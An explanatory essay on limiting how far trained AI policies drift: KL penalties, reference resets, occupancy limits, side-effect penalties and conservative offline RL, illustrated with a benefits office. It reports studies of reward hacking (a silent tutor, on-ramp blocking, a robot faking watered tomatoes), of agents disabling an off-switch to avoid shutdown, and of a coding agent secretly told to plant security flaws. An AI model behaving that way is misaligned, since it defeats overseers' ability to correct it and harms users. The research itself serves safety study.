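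Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the general rule. If a program finds the exact optimum each time and then resets its reference, i rounds lead to the same policy as one round with the original reference and a penalty of β/i. The action that began with a probability of 0.001 shows how quickly the original reference loses its hold:

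| Rounds with β = 1, resetting after each | Equivalent β with a fixed reference | Probability of the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 13% |
| 7 | 0.14 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 96% |

No round moves the policy by more than about 0.12 nats, yet the last policy is 6.4 nats from the first.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, found that resetting is more than a roundabout way of lowering β, because the policies a model passes through during training affect how quickly it learns. They constructed a problem in which the initial model gives the best answer at least one time in six. A basic reinforcement-learning method improves the average reward from the start but makes the best answer extremely rare. The program then hardly ever tries that answer, so it needs an enormous number of further updates to learn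 how good it is. A penalty on distance from the initial model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow the best policy is too weak to stop the early mistake.

With resets, the program can use a strong penalty in every round and still move far from the initial model. Huang and colleagues show that after t rounds solved exactly, the expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most β × ln(C)/t, where C is the average number of attempts the initial model needs to produce a best answer. If C is 6 and β is 1, the shortfall after ten rounds is at most 0.18 points. They also prove a version for rounds solved only approximately, in which, for most questions, the program keeps producing best answers at least half as often as the initial model did.

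"Best" here means best according to the reward. Resets preserve behaviour that earns high reward, but the program gradually loses whatever else the original reference contained.

Experiments on resets have mixed results. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and had a stronger reward model compare the summaries with reference ones:

| Model | Wins with a fixed reference | Wins with resets |
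|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Lowering β with a fixed reference did not reproduce the gain for the one model tested, which supports the view that the route matters. On a broader set of instructions, though, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for one model size (17.4% against 16.9%) and worse for the other two (27.1% against 27.6%, and 49.2% against 52.8%).

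*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, advises more caution. It describes runs in which the reward rises steadily while the model's distance from the reference grows without limit and its results on separate test questions fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. Resetting the reference would make the measured distance small again without undoing the damage. If the reference is there to preserve the original model's abilities, the paper recommends leaving it fixed and either raising β or stopping sooner. A government that rewrote its constitution each year to match what it had just done would have the same problem, since every new proposal would look like a modest departure.

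### Reference penalties in 2026

Whether developers still use a fixed reference policy depends largely on where the reward comes from. Lambert reports that most training on human preferences still penalises distance from a fixed reference policy. The reward in this training is usually another model's prediction of what people would prefer, which can be wrong for unfamiliar answers.

Many developers have dropped the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy when training on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a large Chinese language model, removed the penalty from training on reasoning "to accelerate RL improvement". It also found that training for one goal after another can gradually erode earlier skills. The final stage therefore trained the model to match its own saved versions from the end of earlier stages, using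 these old policies as teachers.

In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert says that the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues, however, list Kimi's developers among those who kept the penalty in 2025 for stability. The two accounts may refer to different models or use different definitions of a penalty. Huang and colleagues show that the method behind the 2025 Kimi models has much the same effect as a KL penalty whose reference policy is regularly reset, although its formula looks different.

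Lambert also worked on TMax, a recipe for training models to complete command-line tasks. In the lecture he reports that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set β to zero. According to *Tmax* (2026), the team instead used Qi and colleagues' limit on how far a token's probability may move. Training became less stable when tasks took more than ten turns, but not when they took fewer than five. Lambert concludes that for such tasks, drift from the policy that generated the data is now a bigger problem than drift from the initial model.

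Smaller experiments also suggest that penalising a model for moving away from a fixed reference policy often does little for checkable tasks, and sometimes does harm. When Ackermann and colleagues trained models on school maths problems with a rule-based reward, the penalty cut a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and left a larger one's almost unchanged (72.9% without it, 72.4% with it). *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) found that the penalty had no noticeable effect on training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) instead measured the penalty from the policy that had generated the latest data, and removing it made training collapse when rewards came only at the end of a task.

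These developers are like a government that has given up its constitution but still limits how much policy can change each year. They can check each answer automatically and go back to a saved model if training fails, but a government can rarely do either.

### Close to an imitation, far from the people

Before reinforcement learning, a language model largely imitates people, because it learned to predict what they would write. A developer who keeps a program close to such a model may hope that it will also stay close to what those people would do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, explain why this can fail.

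Part of the trouble is that KL divergences do not combine as ordinary distances do. Two towns that are each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other, but KL divergence gives no such guarantee for policies. Suppose experienced officers at the benefits office never approve a claim without proof of identity. Their files can't establish this with certainty, so an imitation trained on the files gives such approvals a probability of 0.1%. The officers' KL divergence from the imitation is only 0.001 nats, and a program that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it. But the program sometimes approves claims without proof of identity, so its divergence from the officers is infinite. If these approvals also earn an extra point of reward, a penalty on divergence from the imitation with β at 0.1 lets the program make them 96% of the time.

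More files would reduce that 0.1% if they contained claims of the same kind. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about situations that have never occurred before, where the amount of past data makes almost no difference.

The theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express about how the trusted people choose their actions. It gives shorter programs more weight at the start, halving the weight for each extra bit of length, and then updates the weights as it observes what people do. The argument goes as follows:

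- Take any hypothesis that fits the people's behaviour so far, and pick an event that has never happened, such as the first claim from a new kind of worker.
- Write a second hypothesis that agrees with the first until that event, and from then on chooses whatever earns a nearly maximal reward. It needs only a few extra instructions, to recognise the event and to search for rewarding actions.
- The second program is slightly longer, so it starts with less weight. But the two have made identical predictions about every past action, so no amount of past data can change their relative weight.
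- When the event happens, the imitator therefore still gives some probability to reward-maximising behaviour. A program that adopts this behaviour departs from the imitation by no more than roughly the length of the extra instructions.

If those instructions took 30 bits, the altered hypothesis would have about a billionth of the original's weight, and switching to it would use about 21 nats of the budget. (Real instructions would probably be longer.) The program has to make this switch only once. After it begins to act in the new way, its own recent actions become evidence for the altered hypothesis, so the imitator assigns more probability to similar actions. A budget that looks strict when spread over thousands of decisions may therefore be large enough to allow a permanent change.

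More data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events unprecedented. After many years of records, an unprecedented event has to be more complicated, so the instructions for recognising it get longer. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

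No real computer can run the imitator in the theorem. The theorem also shows only that a highly rewarded policy exists within the budget, not that a particular program will find it, and this is worrying only if nearly maximal reward goes with bad behaviour. The 2025 abstract describes all leading language models as penalised for distance from a predictive model. The changes at GLM-5 and Kimi have made that description out of date, but the argument still applies wherever a developer relies on such a penalty.

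### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice by training a program to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. An existing language model, Mixtral, wrote the student's lines and served as the reference for the teacher. Another model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was the total of these ratings. Each conversation was 256 tokens long.

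The researchers had trouble finding a workable fixed β. With a low penalty, a successful strategy earned so much reward that the penalty no longer mattered, and with a high one the program learned nothing. They instead built the program so that its total KL divergence from Mixtral over a conversation could not exceed a set budget. They trained three programs with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

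The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and silence left room for many such replies. Most of the teacher's divergence from Mixtral came near the beginning, when it established the pattern. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing added very little divergence. When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted still more empty replies into the conversation.

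A budget of 10 nats lets a program always do something that its reference does in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues did not measure how often human teachers keep responding to a student with silence, but they think it implausible that even one teacher in 22,000 would. If they are right, the program was further from human teachers than from the model that imitated them.

They also had another language model, GPT-3.5, compare pairs of conversations. It rated the original model's teaching above the 10-nat programs' in 84.7% of pairs and above the 20-nat programs' in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat programs above the 20-nat ones in 82.3%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat programs were silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat programs were silent more often. The average divergence per token was nevertheless lower, so a developer who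 watches only that average could miss the silence.

The experiment supports the claim that a program can find and amplify a simple behaviour to which the imitation assigns a low probability. It is weaker evidence for the theorem as a whole. The theorem depends on behaviour being simple because it earns a high reward, but silence is simple for other reasons. The conversations also contained no clearly unprecedented event.

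### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitation instead of tightening the budget. Their imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda had developed in earlier work, keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

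Suppose the benefits office has three plausible accounts of how its experienced officers would treat an unusual claim:

| | Approve without a visit | Visit first | Ask an officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First account | 20% | 80% | – |
| Second account | 25% | 75% | – |
| Third account | 0% | 100% | – |
| Cautious imitator | 0% | 75% | 25% |

As long as the true account is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the officers would. The program's departure from the imitator is then always at least as large as its departure from the officers, so a limit on the first also limits the second. An action the officers would never take has a probability of zero, however large the reward. The true account stays in the set with high probability if it was among the original hypotheses and the imitator discards unlikely ones slowly enough.

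The drawback is that someone has to answer the imitator's questions. The earlier work proved that the cubed probabilities of asking, summed over all decisions, have a finite total. The imitator must therefore ask less and less often overall, but the decline could be slow. For example, the result allows an imitator to still ask about 1% of the time after a million decisions. In a very unfamiliar situation, the hypotheses might agree on nothing, and the imitator would then only ask.

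Nobody can run the exact version of this imitator either, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. One might train several models and use them to represent the different hypotheses, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might leave out the same possibility.

### Precedent in a new situation

Courts and public offices also try to infer what trusted people would do from their past decisions. Suppose every employee who claimed benefits had payslips and an employer who could confirm them, and officers approved these claims without a visit. The files are equally consistent with a rule that payslips are enough and a rule that an employer must also be available to confirm them.

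Then people who find work through phone apps begin to file claims. They have detailed payment records but no employer, so the two rules now give opposite answers. Another 100,000 files on ordinary employees would not help anyone choose between the rules. An official who wants to save money on visits can adopt the first rule and sincerely describe this as following precedent.

Precedent has some protections that a record of actions lacks. Judges usually give reasons, and a reason can rule out interpretations that the bare decision leaves open. If an officer had written that employers are hard to fool and payslips are easy to forge, the first rule would look much weaker. In court, opposing sides also argue for different interpretations, so the person who gains from one cannot choose it alone. Few officials search for profitable interpretations as thoroughly as an optimising program would. But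 people write their reasons with familiar cases in mind, and the officer who worried about forged payslips may never have thought about records that come straight from an app.

In such a case the office would learn more by asking experienced officers than by studying the files again. But Cohen and colleagues' imitator asks people who already have a way of handling the situation, and the officers may not have one for a new kind of work. Their answer would then be a new judgement with no record of success. It could still be better than a guess from old files, since officers know things the files don't record, but the office would have to treat it as an experiment.

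This suggests that an office would do better to review unfamiliar cases as well as large departures from current practice, even when the proposed treatment is ordinary. If it reviewed only large departures, the app workers' claims would go through without review, because approving someone with good payment records looks like what the office has always done.

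## Measuring how large a change is

An office that wants to review large policy changes has to decide how to measure their size. It could look at how much the probabilities of its decisions change, how often different situations arise afterwards, what it could still achieve, or how hard the change would be to reverse. A change can be small by one of these measures and large by another.

### Averages and the people behind them

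Trust-region methods usually limit the average KL divergence across situations, so a drastic change for a small group adds very little to that average.

Imagine that one claim in a thousand comes from someone who is terminally ill. Officers pay almost all of these people at once and visit only 1% of them first. If a new policy visits 99% of them first, the divergence for this group is:

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.50 nats

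Averaged over all claims, that is 0.0045 nats. If an office treated everyone alike and raised the share of claims it approved without a visit from 20% to 24%, the change would be slightly larger, at 0.0048 nats. Both changes are well within a limit of 0.01.

With 100,000 claims a year, the even change lets 4,000 more people skip a visit. The concentrated change makes about 98 dying people wait for a visit they would previously have skipped. KL divergence doesn't depend on who these people are or how the wait affects them. It would be the same if the office had instead stopped visiting a group that it used to visit 99% of the time.

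A limit on the largest divergence in any situation would block the concentrated change, but only if the program checked a claim involving terminal illness. A batch of 500 claims has a 61% chance of containing none. The office must also have recorded terminal illness. Scott complained that planners worked with standardised citizens who needed so many square feet of housing and litres of water, but had no history or tastes. If the office's records left out terminal illness in the same way, the change would look like a rise in visits of a tenth of a percentage point.

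### Accidents and loopholes

Some people who work on AI safety suspect that a KL limit protects better against accidents than against a search for loopholes. Random training errors would probably spread over many situations, and few would affect terminally ill claimants. A program that maximises a reward searches for the situations where a change increases it most. If a mistake in the reward added one point for each visit to a terminally ill claimant, the switch would gain about 0.00098 points per claim on average. A penalty of 0.1 points per nat would subtract only 0.00045, so the program would make the switch.

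How much this matters depends on whether the limit applies to the total or to the average. If a year of decisions could differ from the old policy by at most 0.01 nats in total, an outcome that used to have a 1% chance could rise to at most 2.7%, however hard the program searched for it. But an average of 0.0045 nats per claim adds up to 450 nats over 100,000 claims, which is enough to make some extremely unlikely outcomes certain.

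### From actions to situations

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested how well different limits prevent a program from exploiting a flawed reward. In one of their simulations, the program controls a few self-driving cars that share a motorway with human drivers. The true aim is to shorten everyone's total commute, but the program instead maximises a measurable proxy reward, average speed. Under normal driving, higher speeds are correlated with shorter commutes. But when the program maximises average speed, the cars learn to block the on-ramps, which keeps motorway traffic flowing freely while drivers stuck on the ramps wait indefinitely.

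Human drivers almost never stop for good on an on-ramp, so the link between speed and commuting time had never been tested there. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend limiting changes in the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy leads to each pair of situation and action:

occupancy(s, a) = (1 − γ) × expected sum of γᵗ over every time t at which the policy is in situation s and takes action a

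The factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies of all pairs add up to 1. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures the difference between two policies. It equals the sum, over all pairs, of the squared new occupancy divided by the old occupancy, with 1 subtracted from the total. It penalizes pairs that were rare under the baseline policy much more heavily than KL divergence does.

If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the baseline policy, then:

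true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the baseline policy. One way to derive the bound is to split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. A program can raise its score through either part, but for a given change in occupancy the remainder can add at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any gain beyond that must come from the part that follows the true reward.

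The choice of measure matters a great deal in the earlier example of the queue for visits. The office goes from 20% to 30% in every week, and the share of weeks with a long queue falls from 90% to 50%. χ² is 0.06 if we count only the change in decisions, but 1.95 if we also count the change in the queue. With a correlation of 0.9, the proxy must therefore rise by more than 0.61 standard deviations to guarantee any true gain, compared with 0.11 if the queue had stayed the same.

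Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no limit on action probabilities can give such a guarantee in general, because a small change in how a program acts in one situation can make a bad situation much more likely later. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, the proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. The program learns to give slightly less insulin in each dose, which barely changes its actions, but the patient's glucose eventually goes far outside the healthy range.

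They tested the limits in five simulations, two of which are already described. In the other three, a program set lockdown rules in a pandemic under a reward that ignored political costs, a chatbot learned from a weak model of human preferences, and a robot in a simple grid watered tomatoes but also scored points for standing where all the tomatoes looked watered. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. The columns use different scales.

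| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL limit on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² limit on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| χ² limit on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

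Limits on actions worked much better against loopholes than would be expected from the suspicion about KL. They prevented the collapse in every simulation, although for the pandemic and glucose they only brought the program back to about the baseline. The occupancy limit beat the baseline in all four simulations where Laidlaw and colleagues tried it, by a large margin for glucose. A χ² limit on only how often each situation arose also beat the baseline in all four. It did better than the occupancy limit in the pandemic simulation, scoring −10.68, but its score of −2.18 in traffic was barely above the baseline.

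These results use the best penalty strength that the researchers tried, and they needed the true reward to know which was best. The theorem also assumes that someone knows the correlation r, which an office could estimate only by judging a sample of its cases directly. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated occupancy by running the new policy in a simulator and training a second program to tell the new policy's behaviour from the baseline's. An office without a simulator would find out how occupancy had changed only after adopting the new policy.

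For a chatbot that answers once, limits on occupancy and on actions are equivalent, because no later situation depends on the answer. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ once developers trained language models to hold long conversations and use tools. Developers now do this routinely, but not all of them follow the 2024 recommendation to limit occupancy. For instance, the TMax recipe for command-line tasks limits changes in token probabilities instead.

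### Small on the training data, large elsewhere

An average also depends on which cases go into it. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared ordinary language models with versions that developers had trained to reason step by step. They measured the KL divergence separately for different kinds of prompt:

| How developers trained the reasoning model | Factual questions | Ethical judgements | Prompts likely to draw toxic replies |
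|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 8 | 19 | 346 |
| Imitating written examples of reasoning | 294 | 410 | 474 |
| Imitating a stronger reasoning model | 12 | 27 | 357 |

The measured change in the model trained by reinforcement learning varies about fortyfold depending on the prompts. Some of this variation may be due to the length of the replies, since small differences at each token add up over a long reply.

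Kini and colleagues found that models with the largest divergence tended to behave worst, but the link is loose because two models can move equally far in different directions. On the toxic prompts, reinforcement learning and imitation of a stronger model produced almost the same divergence, but the resulting models had average toxicity scores of 31% and 20% respectively, compared with 18% for ordinary models.

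Training usually measures divergence only on the training prompts. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, explain why this reveals little about divergence on other prompts. Near the starting point, a change in a model's parameters adds to the measured KL divergence only to the extent that it affects replies to the training prompts. The penalty therefore does almost nothing to prevent changes that affect only replies to other prompts.

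The experiment used reinforcement learning to make a small reasoning model refuse harmful requests. During training, every prompt came with an instruction to check whether the request was safe. The tests left this instruction out because people who download an open model may not add it. The measured divergence during training stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token.

If a reply's total divergence is κ nats, the chance that the reply is unsafe can change by at most √(κ/2). For the divergence of a single token, this limit would be about 3 percentage points. But replies averaged roughly 770 tokens, so the total could be nearly 1.5 nats and the limit about 85 percentage points. This limit is weak, and it covers only prompts that include the safety instruction.

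The training hardly changed the share of unsafe replies in the tests, which went from 15.4% to 15.2%. It may have affected the model's maths, which it wasn't meant to change. The model solved 176 of 200 maths problems, down from 186, and left 49 without a final answer, compared with 23 to 26 for the other versions. The drop in correct answers could just about be chance, so this is only suggestive evidence of a change outside the training prompts.

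Latif and colleagues had more success with a method that pulls the model's parameters back towards their original values. It cut unsafe replies to 9.9%, compared with 13.8% for the same method without the pull, and the model still solved 185 maths problems. A small change in parameters can greatly alter behaviour, but a limit on parameter changes does not depend on which prompts someone chose to measure. The researchers trained each version only once, so the result needs repeating.

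An office would make the same mistake if it compared decisions before and after a reform using only claims from ordinary employees. Even if those decisions matched closely, the comparison would not show whether decisions had changed for people who find work through apps.

### Keeping other goals within reach

Action probabilities and occupancy describe what a policy does. Some researchers instead measure what a program could still do afterwards. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines how reachable one situation is from another. If N is the number of steps it takes to get there, and the program takes the best route, then:

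reachability = expected value of γ to the power N

With γ at 0.9, a situation three steps away scores 0.73, one ten steps away scores 0.35, and an unreachable one scores 0. The relative reachability penalty compares these scores with those that would have resulted if the program had done nothing, and adds up the decreases. As γ approaches 1, the score approaches the probability of ever reaching the situation, so the penalty is no larger for damage that takes decades to repair than for damage that takes a day.

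Nobody can restore a society exactly, if only because everyone in it will have aged. The paper therefore includes a version that gives partial credit for getting close, based on a measure of how different two situations are. Whoever chooses that measure has to decide which differences matter.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced situations with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer gives the program a set of extra goals. The program doesn't pursue them, but it estimates how well it could pursue each one after taking an action, compared with after doing nothing:

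penalty = sum over the extra goals of |value attainable after the action − value attainable after doing nothing|

The program divides this by the total value attainable after doing nothing, multiplies it by a chosen weight λ, and subtracts the result from its reward.

For the benefits office, the extra goals might be to pay people quickly, to catch errors, and to help people who struggle with forms. Suppose it could reach scores of 60, 50 and 40 on these if it changed nothing. Approving 30% of claims without a visit might change the scores to 62, 49 and 40, a total change of 3 out of 150, or 2%. If the office instead kept the share at 20% but replaced its experienced visiting officers with contractors who fill in a checklist, the scores might become 60, 35 and 25, a total change of 30 out of 150, or 20%. Measured by action probabilities, this second change would be zero, because the office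 would visit the same claimants as before.

The extra goals don't have to include the right one. Turner and colleagues generated 30 goals at random for programs in small grid worlds and found that as few as five could be enough to stop a program from pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck forever. A stuck crate interferes with so many possible goals that a random sample is likely to include some of them. Scott admired similar reasoning in a leaflet from Yale's health clinic, which recommended a varied diet because scientists had probably not yet discovered every essential nutrient.

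The penalty also covers gains in what the program can achieve. Turner and colleagues included gains because a program that avoids being switched off can better pursue almost any goal, and penalising only losses would not discourage this. Governments have a similar reason to watch an agency that gains powers, since it may become harder to overrule. But the rule would also penalise the office for training its officers better.

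The choice of baseline also matters. A program that compares the world with its starting state may try to stop changes the program didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. A program that compares the world with what would have happened if it had never acted may undo its own work. In one test, a program earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end. The program may then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have been destroyed without it.

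Turner and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The disadvantage is that past damage becomes part of the baseline, so once the office has lost its experienced officers, later decisions carry no penalty for their absence.

A comparison over one step can also miss delayed effects. In another grid world, a program shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so the penalty for disabling it immediately is only 1. Compared with an actual shutdown, the penalty would be 250. The basic version of the method failed this test. An office could excuse a hiring freeze in the same way, by saying it could lift the freeze next week. Predicting several steps of doing nothing after each choice fixes the problem, but it requires a good model of the world.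 The planning programs in these experiments had perfect models.

### Adjusting caution after mistakes

The weight λ is hard to choose in advance. In Turner and colleagues' tests, a low value allowed side effects, and a value above 1 stopped the program from ever completing its task. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight change with experience. They also replaced the estimates of attainable value with scores from any set of reviewers, such as smaller AI models. The penalty on an action is the total difference between the reviewers' scores for it and their scores for a cautious default. After each decision, the program updates the weight:

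new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

Here the loss is 1 for a harmful decision and 0 for a harmless one, and η sets how fast the weight changes. With a target of 5% and η = 0.1, each harmful decision raises the weight by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless decisions to offset a harmful one.

Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems. For each problem, a coding agent wrote a minimal fix, a moderate one and a thorough one. In about half the cases, the agent had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the thorough fix. Ten copies of a weaker model reviewed the fixes without knowing what flaws to look for.

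| How the program chose a fix | Fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal fix | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The program came close to its targets, but it solved far fewer problems under the strict ones. Nearly half of the thorough fixes were clean, so the program could have solved many more problems if the reviewers had been able to recognise them. With weak reviewers, it seems to have met the 5% target largely by using less ambitious fixes. The method did better in a text adventure game with moral choices. With a 15% target, avoidable ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% of decisions, with no loss of reward.

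The method comes with a guarantee that holds even if someone chooses the situations to make it fail. Over n decisions, the average loss is at most:

target + ((λ_max − λ_start)/η + 1)/n

λ_max is a weight high enough that the program always picks the default. If λ_max is 1, λ_start is 0 and η is 0.1, a target of 5% guarantees at most 16% after 100 decisions. If the program learns about each loss 52 decisions late, the guarantee after 100 decisions is only 68%, and it takes 1,000 to bring it down to about 11%. An office that made one such decision a week would need 19 years.

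This guarantee depends on knowing which decisions did harm and on having a default that never does harm. Overman and Bayati knew which fixes contained flaws because they had asked for the flaws. A benefits office might eventually discover a wrongful payment but never learn that a claimant gave up after a humiliating visit. Its obvious default, visiting claimants before paying them, leaves some people without money for weeks. Defenders of small steps similarly often treat existing public policy as a safe default, even when it is harming people.

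The method also controls how often mistakes happen, but Overman and Bayati warn that it is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. It becomes more cautious only after a loss, which is too late if the loss is permanent.

### The cost of going back

Scott's rule of reversibility asks for changes that people can easily undo. To measure this, an office would first decide which features of the old situation it might want back, and then look for the cheapest way to restore them:

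cost of reversal = lowest expected cost of any plan that restores an acceptable version of the old situation

The measure should count money, time and the harm that people suffer in the meantime. Discounted reachability is a simple case that counts only delay and requires the old situation to return exactly.

An office that has gone from 20% to 30% could return to 20% with a single memo if it still has enough visiting officers. But the change removes one visit in eight, so a manager may want to cut an eighth of the visiting staff. The office would then have to recruit and train people before it could go back. Scott quotes the ecologist Aldo Leopold's advice to "keep all the parts" when tinkering. Modern crops, for example, descend from thousands of local varieties that farmers developed over centuries. If growers abandon those varieties and nobody stores the seed, plant breeders can't get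 them back.

An office can also lose skills. Attainable utility preservation can represent a lost skill as a fall in how well the office could catch errors or help people with forms. That fall is hard to estimate in advance, because officers can't fully describe what they notice in a claimant's home. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the program learned what it could achieve from 6,000 practice runs, acting at random during the first 4,000. It could wreck its surroundings and start again each time, but an office might learn the value of its officers' judgement only by losing it. As a precaution, the office could keep some experienced officers visiting, so that they could train others if it reversed the change.

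Trust is harder to represent because it belongs to the claimants. The office could add a goal that depends on trust, such as hearing promptly when someone's income changes. But trust also depends on history. Two offices may have the same rules, staff and budget, but claimants may avoid one because it wrongly accused their neighbours of fraud five years ago. Unless the description of the situation includes that history, a reachability measure will treat a return to the old rules as a full recovery. Even with that history included, no plan by the office is sure to restore trust, since claimants decide for themselves whether to trust it again.

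People can come to depend on a change even when the office that made it can still undo it. If faster approvals mean that claimants get paid within days, some will sign leases or take on debts that rely on prompt payment. The office can go back to 20% whenever it likes, so the change would count as fully reversible under a measure of what the office can achieve, even though reversing it would hurt those claimants. A designer could add the claimants' goals to the calculation, but the penalty would then treat their new security as a change to avoid, as it does any other gain.

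That would often be a mistake, because people are supposed to rely on a benefit. The office could make reversal easier by announcing that faster approvals will last only one year, but then claimants could not safely plan around them.

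## Judging an untried change from past records

When a change would be hard to reverse, an office has good reason to estimate its effects first. Its files can help because they show what officers did and how each claim turned out. Offline reinforcement learning relies only on records like these. But the files record decisions made under the old policy, so they contain the least information about actions that officers rarely took.

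### Why rare actions look too good

Suppose the office handles 20 unusual kinds of claim, such as those from students or self-employed builders, and has approved each kind without a visit only twice. Suppose also that such approvals actually turn out well half the time, and visits 70% of the time. By luck, both approvals will have turned out well for about five of the 20 kinds, giving them a 100% success rate in the files. A program that picks the action with the best record will stop visiting those five kinds of claimant, and its success rate with them will fall from 70% to 50%. It will keep visiting the other 15 kinds, where its success rate will stay at 70%, so no gain there will offset the loss.

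The error also spreads to earlier actions, because most methods value an action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. If a method overrates an action available next week, it will also overrate the actions that lead to it this week.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. They trained two programs on the same records to control a simulated hopping robot. One program chose the robot's movements as it learned, while the other only studied the results. The passive program did much worse in every trial. When they gave a passive program a million records of an expert, it soon rated movements the expert had not made above those the expert had made, and it failed. A program that can act will try a movement it has overrated and discover the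 mistake, which a program limited to a fixed set of records cannot do.

To fix this, they trained a second model to propose only actions similar to the recorded ones, and let the program choose the best of those. They proved that in a world without chance events, an exact version of this method does at least as well as the recorded policy from any recorded situation.

### Lowering the value of rare actions

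Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, lets the program consider any action but lowers its estimates for unfamiliar ones. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had the program choose its estimates to make this total as small as possible:

α × (average value of the actions the new policy would choose − average value of the recorded actions) + ½ × average squared error in predicting the recorded results

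The term multiplied by α lowers the estimated value of actions the new policy favours and raises that of recorded actions. The squared error pulls every estimate back towards the records. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, describes common actions as "anchored" by this pull. The pull is weak for a rare action, so its estimated value can fall a long way.

For a decision with no later effects, the size of the fall follows from a little calculus. At the minimum, a small change in an action's estimate leaves the total unchanged:

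α × (new probability − recorded probability) + recorded probability × (estimate − recorded average) = 0

Rearranging gives:

estimate = recorded average − α × (new probability / recorded probability − 1)

Suppose approvals without a visit average 0.9 points in the files, visits average 0.6, and α is 0.1. The office has approved 20% of ordinary claims without a visit. If a new policy approved all of them that way, CQL would estimate the value of those approvals at 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. If the office has approved only 2% of self-employed claims without a visit, the same change would lower the estimate to 0.9 − 0.1 × 49 = −4.

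The program settles on a compromise. Kumar and colleagues show that it maximises the average reward in the records minus a penalty for departing from the recorded policy. The penalty turns out to be α times the χ² divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues used, applied to actions. With two actions, the better one gains this much probability, up to a total of 100%:

increase = difference in average reward × b × (1 − b) / (2α)

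Here b is the better action's recorded share. With a difference of 0.3 and α at 0.1, the results are:

| Recorded share approved without a visit | New share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 2% | 4.9% |

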